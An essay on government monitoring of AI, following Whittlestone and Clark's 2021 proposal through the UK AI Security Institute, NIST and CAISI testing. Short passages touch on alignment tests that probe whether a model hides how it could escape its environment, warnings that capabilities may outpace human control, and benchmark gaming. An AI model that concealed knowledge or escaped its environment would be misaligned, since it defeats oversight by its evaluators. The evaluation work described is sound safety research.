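# Whittlestone and Clark's Proposal for Governments to Monitor AI Development

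## What the 2021 paper proposed

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments build their own capacity to continually measure what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do and how those systems affect society. Governments already tracked inflation to manage the economy and counted traffic before planning roads, and during the COVID-19 pandemic they relied on basic data about people's health. They had no comparable routine for AI in 2021. Officials mostly convened experts when a problem came up, which Whittlestone and Clark thought too ad hoc and too slow.

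Whittlestone was then a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, which announced the working paper on 31 August 2021. Clark had been policy director at OpenAI and was a co-founder of Anthropic, another AI company. He had also helped create the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly collection of data on AI. Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?*, an account of a workshop from Clark's time at OpenAI, shows that even specialists agreed little on how to measure progress in AI.

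Clark had a commercial interest in the subject, since Anthropic builds the kind of system that governments would test. Parts of the proposal suit developers. Whittlestone and Clark favoured early intervention "with a lighter touch than regulation", and they did not propose that governments collect companies' internal information. But they also wanted governments to publish rankings that could embarrass companies, and they warned against letting industry write its own standards.

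Whittlestone and Clark had the problems of 2021 in mind. Companies such as Clearview AI had spread facial recognition widely. Deepfakes, videos made or altered with AI, were becoming easier to produce. Commercial vision and language systems showed harmful biases, and the recommendation systems of YouTube and Facebook raised fears of radicalisation. Regulation was at an early stage. VentureBeat reported in the week of publication that the European Union had proposed strict safeguards for "high-risk" algorithms, that Amsterdam and Helsinki had opened public registers of the algorithms they used, and that the main federal bills in the United States had stalled.

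### The argument

Whittlestone and Clark start from the premise that AI development moves faster than government. A company can release a harmful system into a mostly unregulated market before any official has examined it, and the government then reacts late and with poor information. Better information would make problems such as deepfakes and biased software easier to address and let officials step in sooner, though officials would still have to decide what to do.

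Much of this information is already public. AI researchers score their systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, they use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to test how well a program recognises objects. Other measures assess the quality of synthetic images or the fairness of an application. Researchers also post many of their papers online for free, so a government can easily track who publishes on which subject.

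Governments can also get some warning of new technologies by following research progress. The technologies that worried governments in 2021 had been in research and development for well over a decade, and a government that followed computer vision during that time could have considered the consequences before the products arrived. Whittlestone and Clark also point to scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. They compare these with Moore's Law, which let policymakers plan for how much computation a given sum would buy in a given year. Policymakers can't use either regularity to predict what people will do with a technology, so the argument is stronger for capabilities than for social effects.

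Whittlestone and Clark conclude that governments should do much of the monitoring in-house. If officials set the objectives, the results would fit the decisions they have to make. The work would also train public servants to understand the technology and advise other departments, and the government could reuse its datasets and tools when its questions change. Universities and companies could do parts of the work under contract, as long as the government sets the goals and keeps the core datasets, search tools and indexes.

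### From a single audit to continuous testing

Whittlestone and Clark define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, such as how well a system performs a task or how fast companies are adopting a type of application. Monitoring means repeating a measurement over time so that officials can see changes and act on them. A government that monitors several fields can also compare how fast they are advancing. If it found that AI for attacking computer systems was advancing much faster than AI for defending them, it could put more money into defence.

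Their main example concerns software that analyses faces. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (sold as Face++), that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. They first checked existing test collections and found that these contained mostly light-skinned people. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in a collection from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type on a six-point scale. The researchers then ran the photographs through the three products and counted the errors for each group.

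| Product | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A customer who saw only the overall figures would have missed the problem. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the collection but accounted for 61.0% to 72.4% of each product's errors. Poorer photographs from the African parliaments might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only the South African photographs, which were consistent and of good resolution, and found the same pattern.

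In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three companies' products in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for darker-skinned women. Gender Shades had not covered these two companies, though Whittlestone and Clark list all five as part of the 2018 project. The timing makes it likely that public naming caused the three companies' improvements, but the comparison cannot prove this without earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos.

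NIST then ran a far larger test. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from US government files of mugshots, immigration applications, visa applications and border crossings, and few outside auditors could match that collection.

These algorithms perform a different task from the products in Gender Shades. A face recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to compute a similarity score. If the score passes the operator's threshold, the system declares a match. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. Most operators use one threshold for everyone, so a group will have more false positives if its members'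 faces tend to receive higher similarity scores with one another.

False positive rates often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often varied by a factor below 3. If an algorithm wrongly matched one pair in 100,000 in the group with the lowest rate, a hundredfold gap would mean one pair in 1,000 in the group with the highest. On the immigration photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from Chinese developers reversed the pattern for East Asian faces. Grother and colleagues also found some highly accurate search algorithms with no detectable gap in false positives, so large disparities are avoidable. A false positive may let an impostor unlock a phone or, in a search of police photographs, contribute to a false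 accusation.

NIST's report supports the case for government measurement, with two qualifications. Grother and colleagues complained that people had cited Gender Shades as evidence against face recognition, though Gender Shades did not test face recognition. They themselves tested algorithms that developers had submitted, some of them prototypes, and NIST states that it does not test the finished commercial products that contain them. An agency would still have to test a product to learn how it behaves in a police station or at an airport.

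Whittlestone and Clark wanted government agencies to test commercially available AI systems for bias using existing datasets. They ruled out collecting new datasets that might infringe people's privacy. They wanted the testing to be continuous because developers keep updating their systems with new data, so a product that meets a standard at one test may fail it a few months later. They also expected companies to reduce bias in advance to avoid bad publicity.

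### What governments would measure, and for what purpose

The proposal covers two areas. The first is the capabilities and effects of systems already in use. Agencies could test these systems for bias and robustness, meaning whether they still work in unfamiliar conditions, and look for civilian systems with possible military or criminal uses. Where no good measure exists, a government could create one. For example, it could collect recordings of many regional accents to find out which speakers a speech recognition product serves badly. Whittlestone and Clark accept that datasets alone cannot capture AI's effects on society, but they see datasets as a starting point for research into how systems interact with social forces.

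The other area is the emergence of new capabilities. A government could count publications, follow benchmark scores and track the inputs to research, mainly computing power, data and money. Comparing scores across benchmarks can be more informative than looking at any one score. For example, researchers have built harder variants of ImageNet, one with natural photographs that systems tend to mislabel and another with cartoons and sculptures of familiar things. If scores rise on the original but stay flat on the variants, the systems have improved without becoming much more dependable. A government could also follow one field closely, such as medical diagnosis or tracking pedestrians across cameras. Robotics would need new tests, because laboratories work in different physical conditions, which makes their results hard to compare.

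Whittlestone and Clark describe six uses for the results:

- Regulators could check whether systems comply with the rules, and check again after updates.
- Officials could publish rankings, for instance of the fairest systems, or an efficiency label like the American Energy Star, so that buyers know more and companies compete to improve.
- Agreed measures would make impact assessments more rigorous and would keep companies from marking their own work.
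- International comparisons would show where a country's research is strong or weak.
- Funding bodies could find neglected fields, and also fields where researchers publish a great deal and make little progress.
- Early warning systems could alert officials to coming risks and opportunities. More computing power tends to make a language model more capable, so a government that knew who was using large amounts of it would know where to look.

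Rankings are a particular risk because developers learn what evaluators look for and produce models that do well on the test without becoming safer or more useful, as Gasser et al. (2026) describe in *AI's Measurement Trap*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, explains in *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) that if the test questions are in the training data, a model can score highly and still fail on anything new. The institute also points out that most benchmarks cover a narrow set of tasks and reveal little about effects on society.

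Clark repeated the case for government measurement in a 2023 handbook chapter, *Information Markets and AI Development*, and added that most governments' ability to understand AI was declining just as large-scale deployment began. One of the chapter's headings reads "Our benchmarks are becoming irrelevant at an increasing rate". He still recommended that governments build infrastructure for monitoring AI publications and connect it to policymaking. An agency that follows this advice has to keep replacing its tests, which is another reason to have permanent staff.

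### Pilot projects and organisation

Whittlestone and Clark advised governments to begin small, and they suggested eight pilot projects:

- Survey AI datasets to find out whom they represent and whom they leave out, then fund new datasets to fill the gaps.
- Analyse publications and technical results to see where a country's AI research leads or lags.
- Host competitions that make progress easy to measure, for example in finding weaknesses in common vision systems or in the abilities of industrial robots.
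- Fund better assessment methods in commercially important areas.
- Track the use of AI for particular economic tasks, in order to prepare for changes in people's jobs.
- Record concrete cases of harm from AI at the national level, on the model of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures.
- Monitor the adoption of AI, or spending on it, sector by sector.
- Monitor what share of the key inputs (skilled people, computing power and data) each actor controls.

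Each pilot answers a policy question, such as which actors a government will need to regulate. None has officials test a model before its release.

The smallest version of the plan would give more money to teams in government agencies that already do similar work. A more ambitious government could set up a new team or even a department. Whittlestone and Clark also described a network of experts from several agencies and universities, coordinated by a central team. They left the choice open because it depends on each country's institutions, and they planned to discuss it with policymakers before recommending anything more specific.

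### The limit on access

In footnote 8, Whittlestone and Clark imagined that governments would analyse what is commercially available and would not seek privileged access to companies' information "beyond the information a standard customer could expect to get". They made an exception for national security, where monitoring would sometimes rely on classified data and could involve companies sharing confidential information with the government about emerging threats.

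The limit makes the proposal easier to adopt, since an agency needs no new legal powers to buy a product and test it. Gender Shades had shown how much an ordinary customer can discover. But some of the proposal depends on information a customer cannot see, such as how much computing power went into a model or what a company is about to release. Whittlestone and Clark expected officials to estimate computing power from research papers, which works only while developers publish the details. In March 2023 OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training computation and data, citing competition and safety.

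The Ada Lovelace Institute used that case to argue for stronger powers. Its July 2023 report, published four months before the British government founded its AI Safety Institute, found that the government still lacked the capacity to monitor AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute adopted the 2021 definitions and the advice to start with pilots. It went further than footnote 8 on access, suggesting that government could require developers to report such facts in a standard form and could ask leading laboratories to tell it when they begin large training runs. This design is more convincing for early warning because it does not depend on what companies choose to publish.

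### Predictions and objections

Whittlestone and Clark predicted what would happen over the coming years if governments did not adopt such a scheme. Companies would exploit the lack of monitoring by deploying technology that harms outsiders, and governments would have no tools to respond. The knowledge gap between governments and companies would widen until some deployment surprised policymakers, who would then pass hurried, imprecise laws. Other interests would fill the information gap, most likely the private sector, which would pay for measurement schemes that served narrow commercial ends. Whittlestone and Clark gave no dates or thresholds and expected only "some version" of these outcomes, so their predictions are difficult to refute. The one about privately funded measurement is the easiest to check.

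An obvious objection to the plan is that a government can know about a harm and still lack the legal power or political will to act. Whittlestone and Clark concede much of this. They describe a "natural failure mode" in which a "measurement body" has weak links to the right parts of government and produces information that no decision requires. To avoid this, they propose starting each project from a clear policy need, with officials who have asked for the answer. They also expect published results to influence companies directly, and the follow-up to Gender Shades supports them. But in that case, Raji and Buolamwini found that the products became more accurate overall as the gaps narrowed, so the companies had a commercial reason to act. Where a remedy would reduce a company's sales, publishing a measurement may achieve little unless a regulator can enforce the remedy.

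Howell (2024) raises a different objection in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?* She accepts that companies know more than their regulators, but adds that even the developers are still learning what their systems can do. She draws on the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, which people can quantify, from uncertainty, which they cannot. If some of AI's effects are uncertain in this sense, a government could collect a lot of data and still be surprised.

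The 2021 paper suggests a reply to Howell. Under its definition, measurement only has to reduce uncertainty, and an outside tester does not depend on what the developer knows. When Buolamwini and Gebru began their audit of three companies' gender classifiers, none of the companies' documentation reported performance on existing benchmarks, and the audit supplied figures that customers could not have found there. Whittlestone and Clark also argue that continuous monitoring would show officials when to call in experts, including on subjects that nobody can yet measure. These points answer Howell well for products already in use, where a tester knows roughly which failures to look for. They are weaker for early warning, because a test only measures what someone has thought to test for. Howell proposes hiring people with practical judgement and knowledge of the industries that use AI, which is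 close to Whittlestone and Clark's case for building expertise inside government.

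## The UK AI Security Institute

The British government started to build this kind of expertise in April 2023, when it announced a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large AI models that companies adapt to many uses, such as chatbots. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, led the taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding. In November 2023 ministers turned it into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. They renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025 to reflect a focus on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons.

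The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute's mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would evaluate advanced systems, research AI safety, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. Its evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's capabilities, risks or safeguards, would cover four areas: misuse by criminals and weapon makers, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and the chance that people lose control of a system. According to the department, the institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and is not responsible for decisions to release one.

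AISI began inside the department with the taskforce's researchers as its core, and it had priority access to public supercomputers. The department promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade if AISI could show it still needed the money. In November 2026 the Budget added £500 million for a package that includes testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The money must also pay for cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives no separate figure for AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with bringing top technical staff into government for less than private companies pay.

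### How the authors' advice changed

In July 2023 Clark published a plan for the taskforce, which he wrote on paternity leave and presented as his own view rather than Anthropic's. Clark, in *What should the UK’s £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?*, thanks Whittlestone for feedback. He sorted the possible tasks into four levels of priority:

- **P0, without which nothing else is useful:** be able to put any prompt to any frontier model.
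- **P1, high priority:** develop evaluations for misuse and for alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend.
- **P2, worth some resources:** study effects on society, improve the science of evaluation, convene experts for a state-of-the-field report every six months, and develop ideas for regulation.
- **P3, nice to have:** award research grants.

Clark wanted officials to check companies' claims for themselves. They would also test for dangers that a government is well placed to judge, for instance by comparing a model's answers with classified information. As an example of an alignment test, he suggested asking a model how someone could break out of the closed environment it runs in, then looking for signs that it was hiding what it knew. He warned that such tests are hard to build and easy to misuse, and that policymakers routinely assume good ones already exist.

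Clark now gave lower priority to some of the work at the centre of the 2021 proposal. He still called the study of AI's effects on society "incredibly important", but he doubted that the taskforce had an advantage over universities, think tanks and companies. He was harsher about regular reports on the field, which he thought could become "potemkin policy work" that looks useful but changes little. He knew such reports well because he co-chaired one of them, the AI Index.

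The larger change concerns officials' access to models. Footnote 8 of the 2021 paper had limited officials, outside national security, to the access an ordinary customer can get. By 2023 Clark expected governments to want to examine models before release, and he imagined a government allowing a release only if its own experts could first test for a particular misuse. He thought about 90% of the analysis would need only an API, which lets software send prompts to a model and receive its answers. Many customers also use APIs, but they cannot buy access to an unreleased model, so pre-deployment testing requires privileged access even when the testers never see the model's code or parameters.

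Whittlestone's position changed in the same way. She went on to lead AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that asked AI laboratories to share information with government. A likely reason for the change is that concern had shifted to general-purpose models. An auditor can examine a face analysis product after it goes on sale, but a dangerous capability in a general-purpose model may do harm as soon as the public can use it.

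### Evidence of influence

No known document shows that the 2021 paper led the government to create the taskforce or the institute. The case for some influence rests on personal connections and similar ideas. Whittlestone and Clark thank thirteen people for discussions and comments on drafts, several of them close to British policy. Tabitha Goldstaub chaired the government's AI Council, and Ghazi Ahamat had written about AI assurance for a government advisory centre. They also thank Matt Clifford, a technology investor who interviewed both authors and helped to design the taskforce in 2023, a role that TIME covered in a 2024 profile.

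AISI's founding document has much in common with Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 argument. The department wanted technical expertise inside government, independent checks on companies' claims and an early warning system for serious risks. AISI's mission to minimise surprise also recalls their prediction that new deployments would surprise policymakers.

However, the department mentions neither author in that document. The technology secretary opens her foreword with the release of ChatGPT, which she calls "a Sputnik moment for humanity". That release is a simpler explanation for the timing. Clark's essay, published in July, came too late to cause the main decisions. The government had announced the taskforce in April, and in June the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced that leading companies would give it priority access to their models. The 2021 paper also did not propose the pre-deployment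 testing that became AISI's best-known work.

The paper probably introduced the idea of governments measuring AI to a few people who later influenced the decision. Ministers funded it because of ChatGPT. Clark's essay may have affected the taskforce's priorities, but the government could have taken the idea of evaluations from the companies, which already ran their own.

### What AISI measures

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models the same kinds of task year after year, so its results amount to the monitoring that Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021. AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. By then, models could complete software tasks of about an hour with more than 40% success, up from less than 5% in late 2023. They also outperformed experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Their success rate on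 cyber tasks suitable for an apprentice with less than a year's experience rose from 9% to 50% over the same period. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete cyber tasks meant for experts with more than ten years' experience.

These figures go out of date quickly, as do forecasts based on them. AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete without help, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing slightly less than threefold a year. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether this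 is the start of a new, faster trend. An official who had planned around the November estimate would have been badly wrong within half a year, which is a good reason to repeat the measurement and not to base long-range plans on it.

AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models shows how a government can use such a series. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so nobody can recall it after its release. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and the developer can withdraw it or block an abusive customer. Officials therefore want to know how long a dangerous ability takes to spread from the best closed models to open-weight ones.

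To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking, the AI Security Institute (AISI) put both through its cyber tests. The most capable open-weight model at hacking when AISI ran the tests was GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. AISI looked for closed models with similar results and defined the lag as the number of months between their release and GLM-5.2's.

| Test | Closed model with similar results | Release of the closed model | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
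|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 months |
| Longer exercises in cyber ranges (simulated networks) | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 7 months |

For open-weight models released through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. If the gap has narrowed, companies and public services have less time to repair weaknesses once a closed model can exploit them. The evidence that it has narrowed is only suggestive, because the two ranges overlap slightly and the later one depends on a single model.

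A lag in months also does not measure how far ahead the best closed model is in capability. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, before GLM-5.2, produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. It is doubtful that the lag would stay at 4 to 7 months after such a large jump. If it did, officials would have expected open-weight models to catch up with them between August and November 2026.

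Much of this series fits within footnote 8. GLM-5.2 is free to download, and Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were on general sale, so governments could have started this kind of monitoring without any special agreement. The version sold to customers may refuse some hacking tasks, however. AISI needs privileged access mainly to learn about a model before its public release.

AISI also studies AI's effects on society. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues, some of them from AISI, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. They found that extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of prompt made them up to 27% more persuasive. Model size and tailoring arguments to each person mattered less. The changes that made models more persuasive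 also tended to make their claims less accurate. This is the kind of social measurement that Whittlestone and Clark wanted in 2021, and few universities could afford an experiment of this size. But a controlled experiment cannot measure how many voters talk to chatbots about politics or change their votes afterwards.

Testing can itself go wrong. In August 2026 AISI had an incident during its own testing, paused the work and later resumed it.

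Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten more countries that have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Several of them formed an International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name is closer to the language of the 2021 paper, though nothing indicates that the members took it from there. Shared methods would make it easier to compare results from two countries, which is hard when their testers use different tasks.

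### Access without legal power

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, because British law gives it no power to demand one. The European Commission, by contrast, can evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. AISI has still found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, but the weakness of relying on developers' consent became obvious in September 2026.

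Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for a small group of approved partners. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that AISI had not received the model, although similar American organisations had. It was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

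Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said that the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed Politico's report the next day.

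The White House then reversed its decision. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that developers could again give AISI early access, and Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, repeats its account that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had privately lobbied for this. The interruption is usually said to have lasted 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1 the gap was at least 40 days, counting from its launch. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that companies were free to share their models, but not whether AISI received any.

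The short interruption exposed two problems. First, AISI's access depends on the US government as well as on the companies, so good relations with Anthropic and OpenAI are not enough. Second, the customer access described in footnote 8 would not have been a substitute, because although AISI could have tested Opus 5.5 after its release like anyone else, Mythos 5.1 was available only to selected American organisations. In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark could assume that the systems worth monitoring would be on sale, but by 2026 this was no longer true of some of the most capable ones.

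Members of Parliament took up the issue within weeks. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists the lack of statutory powers over model access as one of ten critical gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The committee praised AISI's work and wanted to protect it, but concluded that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models or the disclosure of incidents.

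The government had already tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This power would strengthen AISI's position with a reluctant company, but it would be less useful in a repeat of September, because an American company would have to choose between a British legal demand and a request from its own government. A legal duty could also reduce the informal cooperation AISI has relied on, such as early conversations with developers' researchers.

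### From results to policy

AISI has avoided the worst version of the failure that Whittlestone and Clark feared, in which a measurement body is cut off from policy decisions. On 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) sent a four-page letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who published it the next day. Burnham read parts of it aloud at a parliamentary hearing, which is transcribed in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). AISI wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It believed, while stressing its uncertainty, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. It also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026) and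 that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems.

At the same hearing Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. He gave AISI the job of publishing details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting. This is strong evidence that AISI's views reach the top of government, but weaker evidence that they change decisions, because Burnham also credited conversations with other leaders and with the AI companies, some of which had told him that governments needed to intervene. He had also said in September, two months before the letter, that AI would top his G20 agenda.

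No British law yet requires any action in response to an AISI result. If AISI finds that a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer decides whether to release it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee therefore wants the government to define acceptable risks and to have powers to restrict or halt a deployment. AISI would have to be careful in such a system because it already advises ministers on rules for the companies whose goodwill it needs. Those companies would also have more reason to withhold a model from AISI if a bad result could stop its release. Burnham's proposals include independent experts who check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the laboratories.

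## Federal testing in the United States

The United States divided its testing among agencies with different rules on openness, while Britain put its testing into one institute. NIST, the measurement agency that tested face recognition in 2019, publishes its methods and scores. A centre inside NIST tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers and publishes some of its findings. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a classified test of models' hacking abilities and gave the deciding role to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified government systems.

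### Open tests at NIST

NIST's face tests are now close to the continuous monitoring that Whittlestone and Clark wanted. In 2023 the agency split its Face Recognition Vendor Test into one programme that measures how well algorithms match faces and another that covers tasks such as estimating a person's age. NIST regularly updates its published error rates, including those for demographic groups, as developers submit new algorithms.

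In July 2026 NIST began a similar programme for other kinds of AI, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Its tests are "sequestered", which means that developers never see the test data. NIST (2026) describes a procedure with two sorts of volunteer:

1. A data provider gives NIST a dataset that nobody else can obtain, together with a task to perform on it.
2. A model provider submits a model.
3. NIST runs the model on the hidden data in a closed environment.
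4. NIST scores every model on that task with the same metric.
5. NIST publishes each model's name and score, with the margin of uncertainty, on a leaderboard.

Developers train models on huge collections of text from the web, which often include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. In AITE, developers send their models to NIST instead of receiving the test data, so they can't train on it, deliberately or by accident. This protection fails if the dataset was online before NIST received it. A developer could also submit many versions and keep whichever scores best, which would slowly fit the model to the test.

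The first three tasks concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons), genomics data and events in videos. At launch, NIST had results from only one model. It plans to expand the program in four phases to hundreds of tests. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns users not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

AITE's common metrics and government-run infrastructure follow the 2021 advice closely, but its choice of tasks does not. Whittlestone and Clark wanted each project to start from a question that officials needed answered, whereas AITE's tasks depend on who offers data. In the early phases, NIST selects data providers partly by how easily it can add their tests. Companies that expect a poor score can also decline to take part. An agency that bought the product, as in the 2021 paper's scenario, would not need the company's consent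 to test it.

The government has also tried the paper's idea of competitions. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. In the final, the seven teams' systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Whittlestone and Clark had suggested a very similar pilot, but for flaws in vision systems. However, a contest measures progress only while it runs. Whittlestone and Clark knew this from Amazon's robotics competition, which ran for three years. They believed Amazon dropped it because progress was disappointing.

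NIST has done more on assessment methods, another of the proposed pilots. In one 2026 guide, it argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results, and in another it lists the difficulties of monitoring systems after deployment. It is also taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much a model helps someone do something they could not otherwise do. Whittlestone and Clark proposed this work on methods mainly for commercially important fields, while uplift matters most for weapons and cyberattacks.

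### CAISSI and the Chinese models

The centre that tests frontier models opened as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a mission to "ensure US dominance" of AI standards, Robertson reported in *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute*. On 29 September 2026, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). By late October, the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

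The centre's mandate has narrowed as its name has changed. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign systems for hidden backdoors, tracks international competition, and represents the United States in opposing foreign rules that it considers burdensome. The list does not include bias, the main example in the 2021 paper.

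Anthropic and OpenAI were the first companies to agree to give the centre access to major models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Footnote 8 ruled out this kind of privileged access.

The centre's assessments of Chinese models show its methods best. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks before it saw any results, so it could not pick the ones that favoured American models. Two used questions that are not public.

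| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (school mathematics) | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Hidden | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly hidden | 79% | 63% | 46% |
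| Overall capability score | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

The overall score comes from a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)). It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, weighting the five fields equally. On the published scale, a lead of 200 points multiplies the odds of success by about three. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 would solve it about three times in four and GPT-5.5 more than nine times in ten.

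By DeepSeek's own figures, its model was level with American models about two months old. The centre judged it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Most of the difference comes from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, and the model's gap to Opus 4.6 grows from 5 percentage points on the public software test to 16 on the hidden one. DeepSeek may have trained on public questions, but the two software tests also require different skills, so the reason for the wider gap is unclear. Either way, the results support Whittlestone and Clark's warning about companies that evaluate their own models.

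CAISI is an American agency with a mission of American dominance, so it is not a neutral judge of Chinese products, but some of its findings have favoured them. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models behind American ones on both cost and performance, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

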